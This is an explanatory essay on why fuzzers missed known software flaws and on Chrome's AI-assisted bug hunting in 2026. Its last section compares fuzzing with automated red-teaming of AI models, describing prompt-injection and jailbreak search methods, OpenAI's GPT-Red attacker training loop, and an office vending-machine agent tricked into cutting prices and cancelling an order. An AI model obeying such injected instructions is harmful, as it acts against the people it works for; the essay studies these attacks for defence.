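Network Security Services (NSS) is Mozilla's cryptography library. To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking whether it would fit. A longer signature overwrote the neighbouring memory, including a pointer that NSS used immediately afterwards to choose which code to run.

Ormandy (2021) found the flaw and investigated its history as a member of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. The code dated from 2003 and became exploitable in 2012, when developers reorganised it. In 2017 they added support for another type of signature and repeated the mistake. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical. It did not affect Firefox, but it probably affected mail programs and PDF viewers that use NSS to check signatures.

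NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, Mozilla also fuzzed it, and AddressSanitizer easily detects this kind of overflow. Ormandy mainly blames the fuzz targets for testing parsing and signature checking separately. One target parsed input bytes into objects such as public keys, then discarded them without checking a signature. Another ran the signature-checking code, but always with the same built-in certificates. The faulty lines therefore counted as covered, although neither target could pass them an oversized signature. OSS-Fuzz hid this gap by combining the coverage of all the project's targets into one figure.

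Ormandy also criticises the fuzzers' input limit of 10,000 bytes, since NSS accepts much larger inputs. The limit was probably only a minor reason the fuzzers missed this bug, because the key and signature in his example are 2,076 bytes each, and a certificate containing both should fit. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives an example where size limits matter more, a flaw in the XML library libxml2 that requires an input of over 2 gigabytes. The popular fuzzer AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte, because large inputs are slow to run and have far more possible variations.

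Coverage also doesn't measure the values a program handles. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number chosen by the client. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying 4,312, the one number that makes the server divide by zero. Some fuzzers can treat a new range of values as progress, as they do new coverage. Tracking every variable this way would produce too many cases, so a person has to choose the important variables.

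Whether a line triggers a bug can also depend on how the program reached it. Suppose function A fills a buffer to the length the input specifies, and function B calls A with a fixed, safe length. An input that goes through B executes every line of A. When the fuzzer trims its saved inputs, it may keep that input and discard one that reaches A directly, even though only the direct call can cause an overflow.

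Ormandy found the NSS flaw while testing a fuzzer that also records the chain of function calls, but he thinks "even rudimentary fuzzing techniques" could have found it earlier. The case is therefore evidence against the fuzz targets that missed the flaw more than against fuzzing as a method.

### Conditions too unlikely to arise by chance

The flaw in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to decode WebP images, was much harder to find by fuzzing. Apple reported it to Google in September 2023. Five days later, Google released a fix and warned that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. According to Isosceles' technical analysis, *The WebP 0day*, attackers had probably also used it to put Pegasus spyware on a civil-society worker's iPhone.

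WebP's lossless format uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values longer ones. To read an image, the decoder builds a group of five lookup tables from descriptions in the file. It reserved enough memory for the largest valid tables, but it checked whether a table was valid only after writing it. The decoder could therefore write an invalid table past the end of the reserved memory before rejecting it.

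To trigger the overflow, a file needs four valid tables of maximum size, followed by a fifth that is invalid in a very specific way. If one bit is wrong at any stage, the decoder harmlessly rejects the file.

OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed the lossless decoder extensively. Coverage guidance works well when each correct guess reaches new code, as when a decoder checks four header bytes one at a time. It helps little here because the decoder runs much the same code whether a table fills half its space or all of it. If a fuzzer happens to produce a larger table, it gets no new coverage that would make it save that file and build on it.

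After fixing the flaw, Google released a fuzzer for libwebp's Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a short time without finding the flaw. A short run is weak evidence, but Isosceles argues that standard coverage-guided fuzzing could not get through all the intermediate steps unless it started from a file very close to one that triggers the flaw. Isosceles does not say when the flaw was introduced, but suggests that whoever discovered it found it by reading the code.

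Other bugs need more time than a fuzzer allows for each test. The PDF library Poppler kept a 32-bit count of the references to an object. After about 4.3 billion additions the count returned to zero, and Poppler could then release memory that was still in use. A demonstration by GitHub's researchers took 12 hours to trigger the bug, while fuzzers usually stop a test in well under a second.

### Code that no target reached

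In early October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that the existing fuzz targets could not have found. SQLite uses −1 as a column number to refer to a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle this case and wrote to memory just before the start of an array. A one-line query could trigger the flaw.

Google Project Zero (2024), which developed the agent with Google DeepMind, had asked it to examine recent changes to SQLite and look for related mistakes that developers had not fixed. The agent chose a suitable database feature, wrote test queries and ran them until one crashed the program. The team then investigated why fuzzing had missed the flaw.

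OSS-Fuzz's target used a build of SQLite that left out the extension containing the faulty function. Another target had an older copy of the function, from before the mistake. A third setup would have tested the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

Even when Google Project Zero fuzzed a program that included the missing code, it did not find the flaw in 150 processor-hours, although the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. The team used AFL, which is poorly suited to database queries because most random changes make a query invalid. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably be at least as good as the agent at finding vulnerabilities.

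SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it. It counts as caught before release by the measures used for Chrome, even though the continuous fuzzers had missed it.

Low coverage is a simpler explanation for other misses. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub reported 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the standard media software for a popular Linux desktop. The project had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years, but it had only two active fuzz targets, while OpenSSL had 139. Those two targets covered about 19 per cent of GStreamer's code.

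A respectable coverage figure can also leave out whole libraries. Poppler had 16 fuzz targets and about 60 per cent coverage. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also comes with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. OSS-Fuzz's build did not include DjVuLibre, and GitHub's researchers found a flaw in it that let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file.

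Developers may also test only the most obvious part of a library. Exiv2, which reads and writes the information attached to photographs, had been fuzzed continuously for more than three years, but outside researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities in it. GitHub attributes these to a habit of testing the code that reads files while neglecting the code that writes them. Online services often run the writing code too, for example when they convert an image that a stranger has uploaded.

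Similar gaps exist in Chrome. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,233 reports of memory corruption in Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025 by the browser component at fault, and compares them with the coverage that Chrome's fuzzers achieved.

| Part of the browser | Coverage in Chrome | Reports, both browsers |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | 65% | 312 |
| Core of the PDF reader | 63% | 22 |
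| Page structure, layout and document functions | 42% | 400 |
| Functions that pages call for graphics, audio, video and payments | 17% | 485 |
| Browser windows and menus | 14% | 201 |
| PDF layer that connects forms and scripts to the browser | 10% | 34 |

The reports in the table include bugs that fuzzers found, so they aren't a count of misses. The table also doesn't adjust for the amount of code in each part. The JavaScript engine has the highest coverage and hundreds of reports, so coverage alone is a poor predictor of where the bugs are.

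The specific gaps that Zheng and colleagues identified are better evidence. Fuzzers covered only 0.1 per cent of the module for WebGL, which lets web pages draw three-dimensional graphics. Chromium already had rules for generating WebGL test pages, but the fuzz target did not load them. In the PDF reader, the helper code shared by all the targets left out optional functions that Chrome normally supplies, so the fuzzers skipped the code that depended on them. Most of the code that receives messages from less trusted parts of the browser had no fuzz targets of its own.

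Loading an existing set of rules takes much less work than inventing a better fuzzer. A new target can also produce a burst of finds. Over the decade, 59 reports concerned shaders, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Of these, 33 came in 2024, mostly from one research project that had written targets for previously untested code.

### Targets that decay or never worked

A good fuzz target can stop working without anyone noticing. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL stopped building in the OSS-Fuzz setup for curl. Some of curl's targets still worked, so the overall build did not fail. Fuzzing was ineffective for about a year, until the developers fixed the problem in early 2024.

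*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz between 2016 and 2024 to find out how common such decay is. Average coverage fell only slightly when developers did not update their fuzz targets, but about 5 per cent of targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The number of bugs found per changed line of code stayed fairly steady.

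These averages leave out setups that stopped building altogether. For the same projects, 18 per cent of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because builds had broken. Many of those breaks were probably short, since an earlier study cited by Görz and colleagues found that developers fixed 80 per cent of build failures within a day. Partial failures like curl's are more likely to last, because the remaining targets keep producing results.

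Görz and colleagues also examined 322 cases by hand, most of them sharp drops in coverage. In 71 cases developers had added or changed code, and in 27 some targets had stopped building. Most of the rest came from faults in measuring coverage or from counting outside libraries in the total.

Developers working on open62541, a library for industrial communication, made the program stop reading after a certain type of message. In many of the fuzzer's saved inputs, that message came before the part that had made them useful, so the program no longer reached that part.

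Low initial coverage appears to be a bigger problem than coverage decay. In July 2025, 1,665 of the 1,957 targets the researchers could analyse covered less than 30 per cent of their reachable code.

Some targets had never worked properly. FuzzingBrain, a team at Texas A&M University, audited 586 existing targets in 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and found defects in 53 of them. The target for libyaml, a library for a common configuration file format, was supposed to read a file, write it out again, read the result and compare the two. Its author had reversed a check for success, so the target stopped as soon as the first step succeeded. Adding one character fixed this and raised the number of branches the fuzzer covered from 166 to 2,479.

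The comparison in that target was also its only way to detect errors such as libyaml writing a valid file with the wrong contents, which causes no memory fault for a sanitizer to report. A target can catch this kind of logic error only if it checks for the right answer, but fuzzing can work well when developers supply that check. By 2017, for example, OSS-Fuzz had found a mistake in how OpenSSL carried digits in its arithmetic, according to Google (2017).

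### Fuzz targets written by AI

Many misses come from absent or poor targets, so one remedy is to write more targets. Google began using language models for this in 2023. By November 2024 the models could draft a target, correct compilation errors, run the target, fix obvious mistakes and investigate any crashes.

The new targets reached 370,000 more lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects and uncovered 26 vulnerabilities, according to Google (2024). The affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and Google believed none of the existing targets could have found it. The Hacker News (2024) described it as a medium-severity flaw that let a program write outside the memory it had reserved, which could cause a crash or let an attacker run code.

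Another vulnerability was in cJSON, a library for parsing JSON. A person had already written a fuzz target for the faulty function, but the AI-written target exposed the flaw by calling the function differently. As with NSS, the earlier coverage had made the code seem safer than it was.

The 26 vulnerabilities amount to about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines, and fewer than one for every ten projects. OSS-Fuzz had already found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities by then. This first large attempt to fill the gaps in coverage added relatively few, but longer runs or better targets might find more in the same code.

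FuzzingBrain ran a similar campaign on Chrome's libraries in spring 2026. In about two weeks its system produced 472 targets for 58 libraries. An AI agent first divided each library into groups of functions that do one job, such as reading a PNG image. The system then gave each group a danger score:

$$\text{danger} = \sum_{g} \frac{u(g)}{d(g)},$$

where $u(g)$ is the number of risky operations in function $g$, such as copying memory, and $d(g)$ is the number of calls between a public entry point and that function. A function with six risky operations adds 3 to the score if it is two calls deep, but only 1 if it is six calls deep. The score therefore favours risky code that an outsider's input can reach easily.

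For each group that scored high enough, another agent wrote down the library's rules for calling those functions, and the system generated a target that followed them. A debugger confirmed that the inputs reached the intended code, and a short run with sanitizers checked for faults in the target itself. People reviewed borderline choices of what to test. FuzzingBrain estimates that each target took about 30 minutes, compared with one or two days by hand.

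The team filed 30 reports after dropping another 52 candidates that were duplicates, were hard to reproduce or came from faulty targets. By the end of April, the libraries' maintainers had confirmed 16 of the reports and fixed 7 of those. They had rejected 3, and 11 were awaiting review.

Three of the 30 reports concerned the same mistake, an inadequate check that developers had repeated in three places in Chrome's software for streaming video to a television. One change fixed all three. Some reports described crashes that could stop a program but not corrupt its memory. One report of a real crash in Chrome's JavaScript engine was rejected because an attacker would have needed to control a type of file that the engine's security policy assumes is safe.

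One of the more serious finds was in libaom, a library for the AV1 video format, where changing the settings partway through encoding could make the program write past the end of a buffer. The new target found this bug within 60 seconds, so a lack of computing time can't explain why earlier fuzzing missed it. The bug was also in code that writes files, which GitHub's researchers say people tend to neglect.

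Neither Google nor FuzzingBrain compared its AI-written targets with new human-written targets for the same libraries. New targets tend to find a burst of bugs whoever writes them, so some of the success may come from testing in new ways rather than from AI. The labor saved could still matter a good deal, because many open-source projects have nobody with time to write targets. GitHub has since published its own AI-driven fuzzing workflow.

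### What a list of misses can show

People write long accounts of bugs that fuzzers missed but rarely remember those that a fuzzer caught overnight and a developer fixed the next morning. A list of misses therefore doesn't show how often fuzzing fails. If outsiders find six flaws that the fuzzers missed in a library under continuous fuzzing, the fuzzers could have caught 40 per cent of the known flaws (4 of 10) or 99 per cent (594 of 600).

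Continuous fuzzing has also found many bugs that earlier testing missed. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding two related image libraries to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. People had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one researcher had said the easy-to-find bugs were gone. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425. Since much of the earlier testing was also fuzzing, this is better evidence for running fuzzers continuously, with good targets, than for fuzzing in general.

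Continuous fuzzing also shows signs of lasting success in browsers. Zheng and colleagues counted 68 reports of memory corruption from images, fonts, video and similar files in 2016, but fewer than ten a year after 2018. They attribute the drop to improvements in OSS-Fuzz and the retirement of Flash, an old browser plug-in, but don't separate the two effects. The libraries that read these files are among the easiest software to fuzz, and most now have coverage of 50 to 90 per cent.

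Although misses can't give a rate, they do affect how much confidence to take from a fuzzer that finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability, before any fuzzing, that a piece of code contains a certain kind of bug, and let $d$ be the probability that the fuzzers would find such a bug if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability that the code contains one is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the code contains a bug is 50 per cent, and the probability $d$ that fuzzing would find that bug is 90 per cent. If the fuzzers find nothing, the probability of a bug falls to about 9 per cent. If $d$ is zero, it stays at 50 per cent however long the fuzzers run. For oversized signatures in NSS, $d$ was close to zero for years, even though the coverage report showed that the fuzzers were running the faulty code.

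The remedy depends partly on why fuzzing missed the bug. More computing time might expose a bug that needs a moderately rare combination of values, but it would not have helped the NSS targets that used fixed certificates. Even a very large increase would probably not expose a flaw like libwebp's, for which careful reading of the code may be more useful.

The known misses are a biased sample, because someone eventually found each one in another way or with a better fuzzer. Developers can still check whether the same causes exist elsewhere, as FuzzingBrain did in its audit. The audit found defects in 9 per cent of the targets, but repairing them exposed only two bugs in the libraries themselves: a memory leak and a low-severity flaw that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years. The team's test runs lasted only 60 seconds per target, so longer fuzzing of the repaired targets could uncover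 more bugs.

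## Chrome in 2026: more bugs found by Google and more reported by outsiders

In early 2026, Chrome's security team built a system that uses Gemini, Google's language model, to search the browser's source code for vulnerabilities. One of the bugs it found had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to the team's *Stronger with every update* (30 July 2026). Chrome runs web page code in sandboxed processes called renderers, and this bug let a compromised renderer make the browser read local files.

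SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* describes the bug as a failure to validate data in the code that handles navigation. ClusterFuzz had been running for nearly all of those 13 years, but it was unlikely to catch the bug because such a mistake doesn't normally cause a crash.

The team improved the system and used it widely. In Chrome 149 and 150, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose to 536 per version, from fewer than 47. The count for the earlier versions probably leaves out most bugs that Google fixed before release, because those versions cover about two years, yet Google's staff and tools filed 1,130 security reports in 2021 alone.

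### How the agents find, check and fix bugs

Google calls the software around the models an agent harness. It can run several models, and it gives them a knowledge base containing Chrome's past CVEs and full code history. This should help a model find variants of old mistakes. For example, if a developer fixed a function by adding a missing check, the model can look for similar functions that still lack that check.

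A model that reads code also reports many things that aren't vulnerabilities. For example, it may flag a function that never checks the length of its input, even though every caller has already checked it. Google therefore added a second agent, the "critic", which works in a separate context from the first. The critic uses files in which developers describe which inputs each part of the program trusts. Such a description could have prevented FuzzingBrain's rejected report of a bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could exploit only by controlling a trusted file.

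V8 has a stricter check. According to Chromium, V8's developers added testing modes that show whether a crash affects the product or only experimental features. Google's agents use these modes to validate everything they find. Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw in 2024, now runs as a fully automated pipeline that searches V8 for bugs.

Google scans the same code repeatedly because a model may notice a bug on one run and miss it on the next. If each scan has a probability $q$ of finding a particular bug, and the scans are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ scans finds it is

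$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q$ at 20 per cent, five scans find the bug 67 per cent of the time. If the model can't recognise the bug at all, $q$ is zero and more scans don't help. A better model might, which is partly why Google repeats its scans.

Google has also automated much of the work that follows finding a bug. Sorting one report used to take an employee 5 to 30 minutes or more. An automated process now filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity and when it was introduced, and assigns it to a developer. One agent then drafts several fixes, a critic picks the best, and the two revise it in a loop that imitates code review. Other agents write tests before a developer reviews the result. By July, models were drafting fixes for most vulnerabilities, so the 1,072 fixes reflect faster repair as well as better searching.

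Google says fuzzing is still "especially effective" at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. Suppose Chrome crashes only if a user resizes the window during a video call and then cancels a print job. A fuzzer can find the bug just by trying that combination, whereas a model reading the printing code would have to identify video calls as relevant.

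The division isn't strict, since Google also uses language models to catch small changes that make distant code unsafe. Google hasn't published how many bugs each method finds, and in its release notes it credits "Google" whether a fuzzer, an AI agent or a person found the bug.

### What Google's share of the fixes measures

Chrome's security advisories in late March and early April credited Google with reporting only a handful of vulnerabilities. The number rose to 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. The 5 May release, Chrome 148, fixed 127 vulnerabilities, according to Heise's *Google Chrome*, so Google had found 79 per cent of them. In August, Google credited itself with finding 299 of the 327 vulnerabilities fixed in Chrome 152, or 91 per cent. Outsiders, including rival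 browser makers Mozilla and Microsoft, reported the other 28.

Some of the spring increase could come from a change in what Google lists. The notes traditionally highlighted outsiders' finds and may have left out some of Google's own. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from June, still introduced its list as fixes "contributed by external researchers", although the first entry was a bug reported by Google. But the notes already included some internal finds in October 2025, when those for an update with 20 fixes credited several to Big Sleep by name, according to a copy kept by FreeBSD, an operating-system project. The total number of fixes doesn't depend on whom Google names, and it rose from 20 in that update to several hundred per release in the summer of 2026.

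The 327 bugs in these lists had already reached users, so the share caught before release is zero. Google's 91 per cent is the share of them that it found itself, after its earlier testing had missed them.

Google reports that its AI tools check new changes to Chrome every 24 hours and that in May they blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities, including a critical one, from reaching production. Those vulnerabilities came from recent changes, whereas the 1,072 fixes were for bugs that developers could have introduced in any year, so the two figures can't be used to calculate the share of bugs the tools catch before release.

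A fair comparison would follow the changes developers made in May. If people eventually found 10 more vulnerabilities in those changes, the 20 caught by the tools would be about two-thirds of the known total. If people found 60 more, the 20 would be a quarter. Finding them may take years, as it did with the 13-year-old bug. The 20 also excludes whatever the fuzzers caught that month, which Google hasn't published.

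### Bugs that fuzzers could and could not have detected

Google found 195 of the 230 bugs in Chrome 153, released on 8 September, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). The release notes give a type for each bug, and the table groups them by type. Memory faults here include expired pointers, reads and writes outside a buffer, uninitialised memory and confusion between types of object.

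| Type of bug in Chrome 153 | Found by Google | Found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults | 44 (23%) | 20 (57%) |
| Missing or incorrect authorisation | 58 (30%) | 8 (23%) |
| Misleading interface or clickjacking | 17 (9%) | 1 (3%) |
| Other | 76 (39%) | 6 (17%) |

This reverses part of the older pattern in Chromium's tracker, where outsiders reported relatively more interface bugs. Of the ten medium-severity bugs that Google reported on 17 May and fixed in this release, nine involved misleading interfaces or clickjacking, in which a page tricks the user into clicking something unintended. Years of fuzzing would have found few flaws of this kind.

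The contrast in memory faults is less informative. Developers may have fixed the more dangerous memory faults Google found in earlier releases, leaving less urgent problems for September. Outsiders also have to prove that a bug exists, and a crash is the easiest proof to supply.

By October, memory faults made up a larger share of Chrome's fixes. SecurityWeek counts 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 expired-pointer bugs among the 353 fixes in Chrome 156, or 82 per cent of the total. In Chrome 153, memory faults from all reporters made up 28 per cent. Google had begun using broader labels, which might account for some of the difference.

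AddressSanitizer can detect many of these memory faults, so better fuzzing might have found some of the bugs in the surge. The surge also includes bugs that fuzzing was never suited to finding.

### More reports from outside

Google writes that reports rose gradually in early 2026 and that by March it had received "more bug reports than we had in the entirety of 2025". Google makes this comparison in a paragraph about outside researchers, to explain why it changed its bounty programme, so it probably means outside reports. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* interprets it that way. But in the previous clause Google refers to an increase in "all categories of bug reports", and it never says that it excluded its own.

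Google hasn't given the number either. If Google means the total for January to March, reports were arriving at more than four times the average monthly rate of 2025. Many could have been duplicates or mistakes, because a language model can produce a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist. Google's statement is good evidence that it received more reports, but it doesn't show how many more vulnerabilities outsiders had found.

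The release notes are better evidence about confirmed bugs. The table adds counts for Chrome 151 (Google, 2026), a later September update (Google, 2026), and the autumn releases discussed below.

| Release | Fixes | Found by Google | Critical bugs found by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 148, 5 May | 127 | 100 (79%) | |
| Chrome 151, July | 370 | | 7 of 7 |
| Chrome 152, August | 327 | 299 (91%) | 9 of 10 |
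| Chrome 153, 8 September | 230 | 195 (85%) | 3 of 5 |
| Later September update | 108 | 76 (70%) | 2 of 11 |
| Chrome 156, 20 October | 353 | | 1 of 6 |
| Chrome 158, 17 November | 204 | At most 150 (74%) | 2 of 6 |
| Chrome 158 update, early December | 229 | | At most 11 of 21 |

Google found 19 of the 22 critical bugs in Chrome 151, 152 and 153, but only 5 of the 23 in the next three releases in the table. Most of the change came from people at other AI companies. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 156 credits four of the six critical bugs to Xinyang Ge and one to OpenAI's Codex Security. Some entries identify Ge as an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude", Anthropic's model. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 158 also credits Ge with four of the six critical bugs. KBY Technologies' *Chrome 158.0.8127.107* (2026) attributes ten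 of the 21 critical bugs in the December update to Anthropic researchers.

Ge's entries for Chrome 158 show no reward, like Google's own, so counting every unpaid report as internal would overstate Google's share. *Chrome 158 Patches 204 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google had paid for five outside reports and had yet to decide on payment for 36. Adding at least 13 unpaid reports from Ge brings the outside total to at least 54, nearly twice the 28 in Chrome 152, even though the release cycle for Chrome 158 was two weeks instead of four.

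The distinction between internal and external bug reports has also become less meaningful. Google was one of about 50 organisations with access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had already helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. A bug found with an Anthropic model counts as internal if a Google employee finds it and external if an Anthropic employee does. A rise in external reports used to suggest that more people were looking for bugs, or that they were finding ones Google's methods missed, but now it may only mean that another company has decided to scan Chrome.

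Independent researchers were still finding dangerous bugs. Google paid $97,000 for a report of a graphics flaw that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, and fixed it in Chrome 149, according to SecurityWeek. In June, Google fixed a memory error in V8 that attackers were already exploiting. An anonymous researcher had reported it on 27 April and received $55,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)*.

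Chrome 153 fixed another exploited memory error in V8. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts it as the seventh exploited Chrome flaw of the year. Jihyeon Jeong, a researcher at Seoul National University, reported it on 6 August and received $2,500. V8 has some of the best fuzzing coverage in Chrome, and Google's AI agents search it as well. Dangerous memory errors still got past both methods, though these two cases can't show how often that happens.

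### New bounty rules

Google changed its bounty rules in 2026 to direct outsiders towards bugs that its internal tools miss, and to make reports easier for its automated system to process.

In the spring, Google set a base reward of $500 for memory-safety bugs, with more for bugs that an attacker can easily reach or exploit. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their previous level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also phased out recent bonuses for showing that a bug lets an attacker run code or read and write arbitrary memory. It kept the top reward of up to $250,000 for a complete attack and expected its total payments across all products to exceed the 2025 record.

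Google now wants a short report with a file that reproduces the bug, since AI has made long explanations easy to produce and Google's own tools can explain the cause. Chromium says its staff are rejecting more reports that don't follow the guidelines. It also published a file that researchers can give their AI agents to help find relevant bugs, so it is still encouraging outsiders to use AI.

Mozilla changed its Firefox bug bounty program in March. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case for any reward. Mozilla had received more duplicate reports, and some researchers had found bugs before its internal tools did, so it extended the period reserved for those tools to seven days. It also restricted its highest rewards to attacks that take over Firefox's most privileged process.

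The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for bugs in widely used open-source software, paused new reports because of the volume of AI-assisted research. Google's open-source bounty temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek.

If outside reports on Chrome now fall, Google's internal testing will be only one possible reason, because lower rewards and stricter rules could also reduce the count. Suppose outsiders file 2,000 reports in one half-year. If lower rewards then lead them to file 30 per cent fewer, and Google rejects 30 per cent of those under the stricter rules, 980 will remain, even if Chrome contains as many bugs as before.

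Reports could also rise while the number of remaining bugs falls, if outsiders get better models. Google's October increase in the base reward, to $2,000, encourages more reports as well. Complete attacks might give a steadier measure because the top reward stayed the same, but there are few of them, and better models make them easier to build too.

Google has read too much into a fall in outside bug reports before. In August 2012 the Chromium Blog (2012) described a "significant drop-off" in these reports as a sign that bugs were becoming harder to find, and Google raised rewards in response. Yearly outside reports fell in 2013, but by 2016 they were well above the 2012 level.

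### A large remaining supply or a one-time backlog

The surge can be interpreted in two ways, and in both, fuzzing missed these bugs. One interpretation is that many more remain and better models will keep finding them. The other is that Google is clearing a backlog that built up over many years, much as OSS-Fuzz did when it first tested existing projects, and that the number of finds will soon drop as fewer bugs are left.

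The number of fixes per release is a poor guide to how many bugs Google is currently finding, because many bugs wait months for a fix. Of the 195 bugs found by Google and fixed in Chrome 153, 139 (71 per cent) had been reported before July. Even if Google stopped finding bugs, its releases could still contain many fixes for some time.

Only three of the high-severity bugs that Google found and fixed in Chrome 158, released in mid-November, had been reported before October. The serious bugs fixed in autumn were therefore mostly recent discoveries, not leftovers from the spring scans. Together with the 229 fixes in the December update, this suggests that the supply of undiscovered bugs had not yet started to run out.

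A decline in the number of bugs found wouldn't show that Chrome has few left, because it may only mean that current models have found most of what they can. If 6,000 old bugs are within reach of today's models, and Google and outsiders together find a fifth of the remaining ones each month, they will find 1,200 in the first month, 393 in the sixth and 103 in the twelfth. Chrome could then look nearly free of bugs even if many remained beyond the models' reach. If a better model arrived in the sixth month and brought another 4,000 old bugs within reach, they would find 1,193 that month instead of 393.

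If the recent finds come from a limited backlog of old bugs, each new model should produce a smaller burst of discoveries. Repeated scans of unchanged code should find little, and most new finds should come from recent changes. Outsiders with strong models should also find fewer critical bugs. If many old bugs remain, each better model should uncover another batch, and researchers such as Ge should keep finding critical ones in code Google has already scanned.

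The age of each bug would be the best way to tell these interpretations apart, and Google already tries to record when each bug was introduced as part of its automated sorting. As a backlog of old bugs shrinks, the median age of newly reported bugs should fall from years to weeks. If the median stays at several years through 2027, many old bugs probably remain, even if the total number of fixes has fallen.

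## Automated red-teaming of AI models compared with fuzzing

AI developers now test their models with automated red-teaming, which resembles fuzzing. A program, usually another AI model, searches for inputs that make the tested model behave in a way its developer forbids. Most of the work described here concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a model asked to summarize a user's new emails might forward them to a stranger because one of them contained an instruction to do so.

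How far Chrome's history is a guide to this work depends on how closely each step matches its counterpart in fuzzing.

### Generating the tests

A coverage-guided fuzzer changes an input at random and keeps the changes that reach new code. Some attacks on AI models work in nearly the same way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes the automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. One of them changes a prompt injection at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to take a forbidden action. In others, a language model writes an injection and revises it using feedback on how the target responded. A highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

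OpenAI went further and trained a model specifically to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training, which repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a task for a defending model, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and submits a final version.
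3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Training then adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. An ordinary fuzzer collects useful inputs, but it doesn't get better at generating them.

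Fuzzers can't find bugs in code that no fuzz target reaches. Each red-teaming scenario works like a fuzz target, because it determines which situations the search can reach. If every scenario involves one model reading emails, files and web pages, the search can't find a failure that occurs only when two AI agents negotiate with each other.

A trained attacker adapts to new scenarios more easily than a fuzzer. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price, order new stock and cancel another customer's order. But people still had to choose the vending machine as a target and connect GPT-Red to it.

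### Recognising a failure

A sanitizer can detect a memory fault without information about what the program is meant to do. Some AI failures can be detected almost as definitively. In Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, a program checks whether the model included the user's private data in a call to a particular function. For failures of this kind, the fuzzing record is a fairly good guide to what automated red-teaming can achieve.

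Other failures are matters of judgement, such as whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon or whether a reply misleads the user. Developers commonly use a judge model to read and classify these outputs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition with 41 scenarios. Of these, 32 combined a programmatic check of the model's actions with a judge model that scored its visible reply, seven used only the programmatic check, and two used only the judge.

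Even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when true failures are rare. Suppose a developer makes a million attempts, of which 100 cause true failures. The judge catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless outputs. The fraction of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}900} \approx 9\%.$$

The developer gets about 1,100 alarms, of which about 1,000 are false. Google's staff used to spend at least five minutes sorting each Chrome report. At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,100 alarms would take about 92 hours.

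A second judge with the same error rate would leave only about one false alarm if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two language models may misjudge the same outputs. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only one alarm in six would be real.

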